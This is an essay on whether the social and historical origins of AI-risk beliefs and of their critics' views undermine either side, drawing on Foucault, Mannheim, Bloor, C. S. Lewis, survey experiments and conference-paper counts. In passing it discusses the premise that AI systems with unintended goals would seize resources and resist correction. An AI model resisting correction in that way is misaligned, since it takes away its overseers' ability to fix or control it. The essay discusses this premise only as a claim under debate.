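A history of this kind can give people good reasons to change how they study and govern AI. It shows that someone chose to describe the danger with probabilities and thresholds, and that others could describe it differently. It can reveal who is missing from the discussion, and it draws attention to the examiners. AI companies constantly test their models, but Anthropic decided which parts of METR's evidence about Anthropic's own progress the public could see. Foucault would have recognised this arrangement, in which the examiner stays out of sight. People who fear extinction have at least as much reason as anyone to object to it.

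This history is not by itself a reason to think the danger unreal. One speaker in *Why They Disagree* compares talk of AI doom to the beginning of a new religion, and argues that it becomes harmful when it controls regulation and restricts knowledge. Foucault's method could help investigate the complaint about regulation. But the comparison with religion implies that people hold the belief without good evidence, and the speaker would have to show that by looking at the evidence.

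Carlos learned nothing from Bob's A if Alice gave everyone an A. Institutes, tests and recognised experts have grown up around the claim that systems with unintended goals would resist correction. Similarly, if these were equally likely to appear whether the claim was true or false, their existence is not evidence for or against it.

The fact that these institutions exist doesn't show that they were more likely to grow up around a false claim, because true and false doctrines both acquire them. In the nineteenth century, phrenologists, who judged people's characters from the shapes of their skulls, had societies, journals and careful measurements, and so did the doctors who studied infectious disease. A critic would need evidence that the people who test AI systems would have reported much the same results if the systems were safe. With that evidence, she would have a debunking argument,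 which concerns the question of reliability that Foucault leaves out. The kind of history he wrote could still help her find one, by showing who designed a test and which results they had reason to publish.

The same goes for the other premises. Knowing why METR chose to measure the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete does not make the agents less capable, and knowing who funds alignment research does not give us a reliable way to align AI. If anything, the history gives some support to the premise that people might fail to stop dangerous systems in time, because officials who have learned to look for the dangers that tests can measure may overlook a system that is dangerous in a way nobody has thought to test.

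## Origins as a criticism of which questions get asked

Someone can accept every result that AI safety researchers have published and still think they should be working on a different problem. A problem isn't true or false, so she can't debunk it as she might debunk a belief, but how the researchers came to choose it may still give her reason to doubt that they chose well.

### What the language of human rights does

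Srinivasan defends criticism of this kind. She thinks feminists such as Catharine MacKinnon share Nietzsche's interest in how ideas affect people. Changing a concept can change which questions seem sensible. Once people say "sex worker" instead of "prostitute", it seems irrelevant to ask whether women would do this if nobody paid them, and natural to ask whether the law protects their rights at work.

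One of her examples is the historian Samuel Moyn's account of human rights. Moyn traces the rise of human rights language to the 1970s, when the post-war order was collapsing. He suggests that this language helped justify Western intervention in other countries after the end of empire. Because its aim is for everyone to have enough rather than equal amounts, it also made growing global inequality easier to overlook.

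The philosopher John Tasioulas objects that Moyn holds human rights responsible for what people have done or failed to do in their name. He compares this to complaining that justice or love hasn't done enough to change the world. Tasioulas thinks human rights are moral demands, distinct from people's fallible efforts to meet them.

Srinivasan replies that Moyn is explaining why the language of human rights succeeded. The idea of a human right doesn't require inequality, but the connection between the two is not accidental if the language spread partly because it let powerful people keep their dominance while appearing to serve justice. Moyn wants people to stop treating human rights as the whole of global justice, which they can do without giving up human rights.

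Tasioulas seems right that this history gives nobody a reason to doubt that torture violates human rights. That doesn't answer Moyn, who is asking what else people might have demanded. Moyn's case is weaker when it explains why human rights succeeded. Like the Marxists Elster criticised, Moyn needs a mechanism, with evidence that human rights succeeded because they left inequality alone. Srinivasan leaves open what the mechanism is.

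A defender of AI safety can say that whether AI might kill everyone is a separate question from how companies use the worry. A critic can agree and still object that people have come to treat extinction as the only thing that could go wrong with AI.

### Why checking an argument does not check the question

A reader who finds the AI risk argument sound has learned that AI is dangerous, but not whether this danger deserves more work than other problems.

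Suppose a donor can pay ten researchers for a year. She has checked the four premises and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people. If the researchers would reduce that chance by one part in 100,000, the expected number of lives saved is 800:

8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.00001 = 800

The same researchers could instead look for errors in the software hospitals use to decide which patients get extra care. She estimates that this would save 100 lives, which is fewer than she expects the AI work to save, so she should pay for the AI work. But if the researchers would reduce the chance of extinction by only one part in a million, the expected number of lives saved by the AI work falls to 80. She should then pay for the hospital work, even though she hasn't changed her mind about any of the four premises.

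The choice therefore depends on how much good the extra research would do, which the AI risk argument doesn't address. A critic can debunk beliefs about this benefit in the ordinary way. If AI safety researchers would say that their work helps even if it helped very little, the donor should not rely on their word. Checking their published results wouldn't solve the problem, because a result can be correct without making anyone safer.

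She also had to think of the hospital software. Someone who hears about only one problem can study it carefully without discovering what she might have studied instead. A history of our ideas can help by giving us what the historian Quentin Skinner, quoted by Srinivasan, calls a "broader sense of possibility".

### How AI safety passes on its problem

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues study how people come to work on AI safety. They examine four of the field's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities sustain an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

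They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group where she reads books like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, then finds forums that discuss how AI will shape the future and how to do the most good. She decides to make a career of reducing the risks from AI and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. She learned about the problem from the same people who taught her that it was the one to work on.

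Money also helped the community grow. In 2022 the FTX Foundation's Future Fund, backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many organisations and individuals concerned with effective altruism and longtermism. Ahmed and colleagues think these grants increased the community's influence on how outsiders think about AI. The fund dissolved after FTX went bankrupt, but the community continued without it. Members work across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, and Ahmed and colleagues expect them to go on influencing the debate.

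Much of this would be true of any successful field. Physicists also have prizes, career advisers and favourite textbooks. Ahmed and colleagues describe one community in depth and mostly leave aside parallel ones, such as AI ethics, so they don't show that AI safety is more closed than its neighbours. But they give outsiders a reason not to infer that a problem is important because many bright newcomers choose it. If newcomers get their reading and career advice from people who have already chosen that problem, many newcomers would probably choose it even if another problem mattered more.

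AI safety is more unusual because it developed largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by working outside academia, researchers worried about existential risk shed its baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. One such strength is presumably that academics often have to justify their topics to colleagues who study something else.

### Which harms count as safety

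AI safety, most simply defined, is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this definition is appealing but conflicts with how people in the field think and talk about AI safety. The definition matters in practice because companies decide which dangers to prepare for partly by what they count as safety.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, make this criticism of frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set their capability thresholds. The frameworks share a focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no trigger for discrimination, so if a company found that its model systematically disadvantaged Black people applying for jobs or housing, its framework would not require it to act. Silva and Oduro note two exceptions. Nvidia's framework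 requires an AI ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

Silva and Oduro then looked for the same pattern in research. They used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total to 6.4 per cent and overtook papers on AI ethics. Of the safety papers, 11 per cent mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. They conclude that whether people call a harm a catastrophe or a bias depends on who suffers it, not on how severe it is.

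Silva and Oduro acknowledge that some of these results follow from their definitions. Their rules class a paper on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem, so few papers about race could have been classed as safety. They have a better measure that doesn't depend on this rule. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. But this might only reflect a division of labour, just as specialists in malaria seldom write about cancer. To show that the victims' identity makes the difference, Silva and Oduro would need to compare equally severe harms to different groups.

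They also found that only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Nearly three-quarters were about how models work internally, how to attack them to find their faults, or how to train them to behave as intended. This is awkward for critics who think AI safety is obsessed with extinction. Fear of catastrophe may have attracted people and money to the field, but most of its conference papers are about more ordinary problems with models. Silva and Oduro did not count industry reports, where companies often publish their tests for dangerous capabilities.

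Their most persuasive evidence comes from papers on methods for making models less harmful. Several found that filters for toxic language and similar techniques harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers presented this as an ethical problem, but it also bears on whether the methods work. A safety researcher who measured only how much toxic language a filter removed would wrongly call it a success, because they had not asked whether it harmed some users.

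### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

People can also question how a field frames its problem while agreeing that the problem matters. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, accepts that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but thinks most people who discuss the risk assume the catastrophe would be decisive. In a decisive catastrophe, a single abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligent system, does all the damage. In an accumulative one, smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

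Her example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then a cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Financial markets collapse, people who no longer trust any source of information can't cooperate to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, all without a superintelligent system.

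Kasirzadeh suggests two historical reasons why few people have studied how present harms might lead to existential ones. Discussion of existential risk began with agents that pursue goals, while people who studied social harms looked at many other kinds of AI. Prominent writers on existential risk, such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, also often held worldviews that some people who studied social harms found objectionable or irrelevant. This is a good use of genealogy because it identifies a question that people may have neglected for poor reasons, and Kasirzadeh then argues separately that the question is worth asking.

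One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity survived and recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can disrupt the rest of the world. The pandemic only partly supports her hypothesis, which requires a collapse with no recovery, because most economies recovered within a few years. She doesn't say how likely her scenario is or how to identify the point of no return. She makes a good case for studying how harms combine, but not yet for giving combined harms as much attention as the failures of superintelligence.

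Her hypothesis also affects the AI risk argument, because an accumulative catastrophe doesn't require systems that seek power. Someone who rejects the premise that systems with unintended goals would acquire resources and resist correction could still fear such a catastrophe. And if present harms leave people less able to agree on facts or act together, people are more likely to fail to stop a dangerous system in time.

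Critics of AI safety may not welcome this way of reconciling the two concerns, because it makes discrimination important to people who fear extinction by treating it as a possible step towards collapse. Silva and Oduro hold that racism against Black people is already catastrophic for those who suffer it, which would be true even if it never endangered anyone else.

### Whether worry about extinction crowds out present harms

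A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Ideology critics add that the distraction serves AI companies, but the simpler question of whether people are distracted should be settled first.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductory texts about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms such as bias, or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect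 the answers.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be. If warnings about extinction distract people from present harms, those who read them should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the large number of tests.

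| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Whether AI could cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Whether AI could cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How large their impact would be | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How large their impact would be | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
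| How likely they are | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely they are | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only the May result on impact fits the distraction hypothesis, and it did not recur in June. The headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But participants in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

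This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Participants could raise one rating without lowering another, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. The experiments also can't show what years of such headlines would do.

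Campaigners have found it hard to interest the public in extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about nearer harms, such as losing their jobs. If they are right, talk of extinction probably has not distracted the public much, though it could have distracted officials.

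Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into steps. Talk of existential risk is supposed to draw attention away from present harms by increasing investment in AI, letting executives dominate policy debates, letting companies frame discussion around the future, and leading politicians to legislate for the future. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

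They find little support for most of these claims. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to 25.2 billion dollars, but the arrival of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Politicians also did not focus only on future dangers. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed several bills about deepfakes and other present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues also argue that attention is not always zero-sum, since people who start to worry about one danger from AI may notice others. They accept that there could be some trade-offs, for instance between cleaning biased data and preparing for systems that cleaner data would do little to make safe. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Readers can check the reasoning themselves, but his affiliation is a reason to ask whether other researchers would have picked the same examples.

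### Where the money and the researchers go

Even if the public cares about every danger at once, a donor can't spend the same money twice, and a researcher who takes a job in AI safety has less time for other work. Public opinion is therefore weak evidence about whether one kind of research has displaced another.

There is less evidence about whether concern with existential risk diverts funding from AI ethics. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who found that AI ethics organisations were still receiving funding. That counts against the idea that they had lost their support, but it doesn't show how much they would have received if donors had never heard of existential risk. Some people in effective altruism expect funding to increase greatly. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, which announces the winners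 of an essay prize from the grant-making platform Manifund, says that funding "may soon skyrocket" because of share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI and the new OpenAI foundation. This is a forecast, and it gives no estimate of how much of the money would go to AI safety.

Silva and Oduro's paper counts indirectly measure where researchers' time went. While safety papers multiplied, ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, or from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent of accepted papers. Papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69, or from about 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. So safety research grew faster than research on present harms but did not shrink it. The counts can't rule out that work on present harms would have grown faster without the competition.

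Researchers could test this by comparing people who narrowly won a grant for AI safety with people who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar apart from the money. If those who missed out mostly went on to study bias or privacy, the grants were probably drawing people away from research on present harms. If they mostly went to work on making AI more capable, the grants were taking very little away from that research.

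### A biased choice can still be a good one

Even if the critics are right that donors' tastes and a few forums led people to study extinction, the question might still be the most important one they could have picked. In the 1960s the United States paid for a worldwide network of seismographs to detect Soviet nuclear tests, and the network's records also helped geologists confirm the theory of plate tectonics.

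So a critic who says researchers should study something else has to say what, and why it matters more. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, at least name an alternative. They say they take both present and long-term risks seriously, but want debate to focus on holding people accountable for AI rather than on superintelligence. They would still need to show that accountability would also deal with the dangers that worry AI safety researchers, or that those dangers are small enough to leave until later.

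Defenders who say that extinction should come first also need to make a comparison. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance and said that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter." This is true, but it would be equally true of extinction by a large asteroid, and that doesn't justify giving astronomers all the money. How much priority extinction should get now depends on how likely it is and how much further work would reduce that likelihood.

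A company can add discrimination to its safety framework before either side wins this argument. Nvidia has done so without removing biological weapons, and critics who want other companies to follow need only show that the harm is serious and that a threshold would help. They have to make the harder comparison when they ask a donor to move her money or a researcher to change fields. The donor with ten researchers would then want to know how many people the alternative would help and how sure the critics are of their estimate.

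## Whether the same explanations also undermine the critics

The critics who want donors to move money away from AI safety also have donors. Timnit Gebru started her research institute, DAIR, in 2021 with grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others. Someone could ask what conclusions those foundations wanted, where Gebru studied and who her friends are. If facts like these count against the argument for AI risk, they presumably count against the objections to it too.

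### Mannheim's paradox

Sociologists ran into this problem in the 1920s. Marxists had explained their opponents' ideas by class position but had mostly exempted their own. The Hungarian-born sociologist Karl Mannheim argued in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929) that nobody could claim this exemption. *Karl Mannheim* quotes his claim that "the thought of all parties in all epochs is of an ideological character". For example, in early nineteenth-century Germany, conservatives used the word "freedom" for the right of each social estate to keep its privileges, while liberals used it for freedom from those privileges.

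If social position shapes all political thought, it also shaped Mannheim's theory. He could not call other people's ideas unreliable for this reason without saying the same of his own. If he exempted his own ideas, he would be doing what the Marxists had done. This problem is usually called Mannheim's paradox.

Mannheim answered that thought can depend on a social position without being false, a view he called "relationism" (quoted in Max Horkheimer, *A New Concept of Ideology*, 1930). Mannheim thought people can still be right or wrong, but some of their claims make sense only from a particular point of view (Mendel, *Mannheim's Free-Floating Intelligentsia*). People who look at a building from different sides see different things, and any of them can be mistaken about what is visible from their side. Once a sociologist knows where a view comes from, she can ask how far it holds, which Mannheim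 called particularization. For example, conservatives may have understood what people would lose when the old estates disappeared, even if they did not see what others would gain.

Someone still has to put the partial views together. Mannheim gave this job to the "free-floating intelligentsia", educated people from many classes whose schooling had exposed them to rival outlooks.

Faragó (2002), in *Relativism in the Sociology of Knowledge*, reports that some critics saw no real difference between relationism and relativism, though he thinks there is one. He seems right, since relativists do not usually expect to get a better view by combining several. Mannheim's faith in intellectuals is harder to defend, because they have employers, patrons and rivals like everyone else. Bostrom, Gebru and Torres all have doctorates, and Gebru and Torres know the other side from the inside, since Gebru once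 worked at Google and Torres was once a longtermist. But none of the three seems detached.

### Explaining true and false beliefs in the same way

Mannheim largely left mathematics and natural science out of his theory, because it makes no difference to "two times two equals four" who says it. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), David Bloor of the University of Edinburgh complained that Mannheim had lost his nerve. Sociologists of science had tended to cite bias to explain why people believed failed theories such as phrenology, but they thought successful theories needed no explanation beyond the evidence.

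Bloor's "strong programme" held that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause, and should be willing to explain sociology this way too. The historian Steven Shapin applied this approach to phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. He found that phrenology appealed especially to people outside the city's traditional elite, and that many of its opponents belonged to the university and the learned societies. The phrenologists were wrong about skulls, but the professors who rejected phrenology also had a social position to protect.

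Critics objected that the strong programme refuted itself, since Bloor's own beliefs must have social causes too. Bloor agreed that his beliefs had social causes, but replied that the objection works only if a belief with such causes must be false or unjustified, and he saw no reason to accept that. He also allowed that other causes, such as observation, help produce beliefs.

This answer protects Bloor, but it means that his method does not discredit anyone in particular. If every belief has social causes, we could have predicted that both the AI risk argument and the objections to it would have them, so finding them does not change our confidence in either. A sociologist who followed Bloor's rules would explain the views of Yudkowsky, Andreessen and Torres by the same kinds of causes, such as their training, their colleagues and what they stood to gain, and would not start by assuming that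 one of them was right.

Bloor's rules are sensible for a historian who wants to know why people disagreed, but someone deciding what to believe still has to ask which of a belief's causes would have produced it even if it were false.

### Debunkers who debunk themselves

Critics who claim that a belief's origins make it unjustified cannot give Bloor's reply. Srinivasan (2015) argues in *The Archimedean Urge* that such critics often undermine their own arguments. Her main targets are philosophers who want to discard philosophical intuitions because those intuitions vary with people's backgrounds. For instance, some experiments seemed to show that Westerners and people from other cultures disagree about whether someone can know a thing when he has good reasons to believe it but is right only by luck.

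Srinivasan thinks the most promising argument for this kind of scepticism is roughly:

1. The origins of our philosophical judgements are strong evidence that we could easily have reached the opposite judgements by a similar method.
2. We should abandon any judgement when we have strong evidence of this kind about it and nothing defeats that evidence.
3. We should therefore abandon our philosophical judgements.

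But the second step is a philosophical judgement. Some philosophers reject it because they think a well-founded belief can withstand misleading evidence about its reliability. Others think a person can rationally keep a belief while believing that it is probably unjustified. Srinivasan suspects that whether someone accepts the step depends heavily on whether they studied philosophy at Oxford early this century. If so, a sceptic who accepts the conclusion ought to give up one of the steps that led to it.

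Robert Cummins, one of the sceptics, replied that his case against intuition rests on psychology and successful scientific practice, not on intuition. Srinivasan answers that scientific practice may show that reliability matters, but that no scientist has ever tested a principle as specific as the second step. Street faces the same charge, because evolution presumably shaped our judgements about evidence as well as our moral ones. According to Srinivasan, Street replies that people widely agree about what counts as a reason to believe something. That agreement helps her only if we have reason to think it is not itself an evolutionary accident.

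Showing that a critic is inconsistent does not defend the belief being criticised. Srinivasan notes that the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus did not claim to believe his own premises. He borrowed them from his opponents to show that their views were inconsistent. If a reader accepts the second step, it threatens her philosophical judgements even if the sceptic is inconsistent. Similarly, catching a critic of AI safety in a contradiction gives nobody a reason to believe the four premises.

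Many critics can avoid the problem by claiming less. The blog post *Self-Undermining Skepticisms* (2015) observes that a person who says nobody can justifiably believe anything cannot justifiably believe that either. It adds that more limited sceptics may hope to escape this fate, but that it can be hard to stop the slide. Whether a limited claim escapes depends on whether the critic's own beliefs have the feature she objects to:

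| Claim | Whether it undermines the critic |
|---|---|
| Beliefs that people owe to their social background are unjustified | Yes, because her belief in this claim also owes something to her background |
| Ideas that eugenicists developed are unreliable | Yes, if she relies on a correlation coefficient, which Galton and Pearson developed |
| People whose income depends on an AI company are poor judges of its safety | Only if she has an income of this kind and is judging that company |
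| A survey is not evidence of danger if people would have given the same answers whatever the danger | Only if she relies on a similar survey |

The last two claims also require fewer philosophical assumptions. Most people already accept that we should discount a salesman's praise for what he sells, whatever they think about knowledge in general. But a critic who makes only these claims has to find out who depends on the income, and she can no longer dismiss everyone who believes in the danger.

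### Assuming the other side is wrong

In an essay from the 1940s, C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for the common shortcut of assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how he came to be so silly, without first refuting him. The name comes from an imagined boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Ezekiel's mother replies, "Oh you say that *because you are a man*," and the boy concludes that he never needs to refute anyone.

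Lewis's other example was a man who works out that he has a large balance at the bank. If you suspect wishful thinking, you have to check his arithmetic to find out whether the money is there, because studying his psychology won't tell you. If the arithmetic is wrong, his wishes may explain the mistake. Lewis also asked the Freudians and Marxists of his day, who traced their opponents' beliefs to hidden desires or class interests, whether such causes taint all thoughts or only some. If all, then Freudianism and Marxism are tainted too, and if only some, we need ordinary reasoning to find out which.

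Lewis's advice works best when someone can check the sum. If a man claims to have a large bank balance but refuses to show you his statement, it is reasonable to ask whether he tends to exaggerate. Bulver goes further, because he is certain the man is wrong before he offers any explanation of the mistake.

People on every side of the dispute about AI do something like this. The most elaborate example is *The Great Idolatry*, the essay behind the Effective Altruism Forum post about the "anti-TESCREAL ideology". Opponents of TESCREAL often call it a secular religion, and the essay objects that this criticism would count against every religion. Few of these opponents think religion is bad in itself, and many want more respect for the spiritual traditions of minorities, so they need to explain why this supposed religion is the exception.

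That is a good objection, but the essay then uses the same kind of argument. It traces opposition to TESCREAL to Catholic attacks on Calvinists and Jansenists during and after the Reformation. It claims that these ideas reached Gebru and Torres through the opponents of the French Revolution, nineteenth-century artists and the activists of the 1960s. The essay calls this bundle of ideas "R9PRESENTATIONALism", after a list of qualities such as "relational", "participatory" and "performative", and describes it as equally quasi-religious.

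The chain from the Jesuits to Gebru is longer than the one from the eugenicists to AI safety, and it has the same weakness. Even if the Jesuits' ideas survived every step, Gebru could still be right that nobody can test a general-purpose system properly. The history is more useful as a parody of the eugenics argument, because a reader who finds it unfair to judge Gebru by seventeenth-century Jesuits should probably also find it unfair to judge Hinton by Julian Huxley.

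Financial motives, like intellectual ancestors, are easy to find on both sides. Critics say that AI companies profit when people fear their products, but companies and investors also profit when people think the products are safe. Marc Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and strict rules on AI could cost it a great deal. Either functional explanation needs evidence that the view spread because it was profitable. Rejecting Andreessen's opinion because he is an investor would be as much Bulverism as rejecting Altman's because he runs OpenAI.

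*Why They Disagree* records how people interviewed on Lex Fridman's podcast also explained each other's views. One speaker attributed worry about existential risk to status anxiety, arguing that prominent men in science are used to being the cleverest people around and want to suppress AI because it threatens their status. Two speakers blamed a century of stories about robots taking over. On the other side, six speakers blamed complacency, self-censorship or denial for people's failure to take the danger seriously, with some suggesting that researchers find it too unsettling to face. The study takes no position on these explanations and offers none of its own.

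The status explanation is weak because it fits either opinion. A scientist who is proud of his intelligence might fear a machine that could surpass him, or he might refuse to believe that any machine could. Unless status anxiety produces fear more often than denial, knowing that a scientist has it doesn't help explain why he holds his view.

### Debunking from within

Jim Buhler applied the method to a view popular in his own community. In the first of two EA Forum posts from March 2025, he argued that longtermists rely on judgement calls, meaning intuitions that the evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines, to decide which actions will improve the far future. Evolution did not select for accuracy in such judgements, because misjudging events a million years away did not cause anyone to have fewer children. His argument implies that people should be agnostic about what would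 help the far future.

One objection is that evolution did not select people for predicting eclipses either, yet astronomers predict them very well. General intelligence can be useful for things that never affected anyone's survival. But astronomers find out whether their predictions were right, and nobody can check intuitions about the next million years this way. The argument therefore seems stronger against judgements that longtermists cannot test than against reasoning in general, and this difference keeps it from undermining itself.

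Three weeks later, in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, Buhler turned to the view that we can expect to do good in the long run by preventing extinction and helping humanity towards "bigger futures". Evolution favoured people who wanted descendants, so people may find a large future population appealing whether or not it would be good. Unlike the explanation about status, this one favours one answer. Buhler thinks the argument may justify agnosticism rather than pessimism, because pessimists also rely on judgement calls about the far future, which evolution did not select people to get right. This is consistent with his first post.

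If Buhler is right, longtermists lose one reason for treating extinction as worse than any other disaster, but they keep their reasons for thinking AI could cause extinction.

### What happens when both groups lose their authority

Suppose a reader cannot judge the evidence about AI herself and has to rely on what two groups tell her. One group is worried about catastrophe and the other is not. She starts at even odds. She thinks the worried group would be four times as likely to sound the alarm if the danger were real as if it were not, and that the unworried group would be four times as likely to be reassuring if the danger were not real. To find her new odds, she multiplies:

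1 × 4 × 1/4 = 1

The two groups cancel out, so she is still at 50 per cent. The table shows what happens if she then learns something that leads her to discount one or both groups.

| What she learns | Odds of danger | Confidence in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 50% |
| The worried group would say the same whatever the danger | 1 × 1/4 = 1/4 | 20% |
| The unworried group would say the same whatever the danger | 4 × 1 = 4 | 80% |
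| Both would say the same whatever the danger | 1 × 1 = 1 | 50% |
| The worried group is half as informative as she thought | 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 | 33% |
| Each group is half as informative as she thought | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | 50% |

A critic who exposes only the worried group can move the reader from 50 per cent to 20, and a defender who exposes only the unworried group can move her to 80. If both succeed, she ends up where she started. The same pattern holds whatever her starting point. If she had begun at 10 per cent, hearing only the critic would move her to about 3 per cent, hearing only the defender would move her to about 31 per cent, and hearing both would leave her at 10 per cent.

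It is therefore not enough to show that a group is biased. The critic has to show that its bias is worse than the other group's, in the sense that its opinion depends less on the facts. Several kinds of evidence could help to show this:

- **Whether the motive favours one answer.** A researcher whose salary depends on a grant to study catastrophe has a motive to believe in it. Status anxiety could push him either way.
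- **How much difference the motive makes.** Someone could measure how far owning shares in AI companies changes researchers' opinions, and how far winning AI safety grants does. If the shares change opinions more than the grants do, the unworried group should lose more of its authority.
- **Past forecasts.** Both groups made predictions about AI five or ten years ago, and many of them have now come true or failed. The comparison would need all the predictions that people made at the time, since members of each group are likely to remember the good ones.
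- **People who reached the view against their interests.** Hinton's warnings are hard to explain by his career at Google. On the other side, David Thorstad developed his case against runaway AI progress at an Oxford institute that effective altruists helped to fund. The group with more members like these has more support that money cannot explain.
- **What happens to people who change their minds.** If doubters lose friends or jobs, the people who remain will agree with each other whatever the truth is.
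- **How many separate judgements there are.** A thousand people who all learned from the same three authors should count for little more than the three authors, whether they are worried or not.

Most writing about bias in this dispute examines one side at a time. Gebru and Torres studied the origins of AI safety, and *The Great Idolatry* studied those of its opponents. A researcher who looks closely at either group will find donors, friendships and embarrassing predecessors, so a long list of them is weak evidence that the group is worse than the one nobody examined. Until someone applies the same measures to both, a reader who has only the two sides' testimony should probably discount both about equally and stay close to her starting view.

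She may do better by asking what the two groups disagree about. In the podcast debates on existential risk, *Why They Disagree* found that about two-thirds of the basic disagreements concerned forecasts or claims about causes, and only about 11 per cent concerned values. LeCun, for instance, expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy does not. Evidence about how quickly AI systems are improving is relevant to that question regardless of why either man cares about it.
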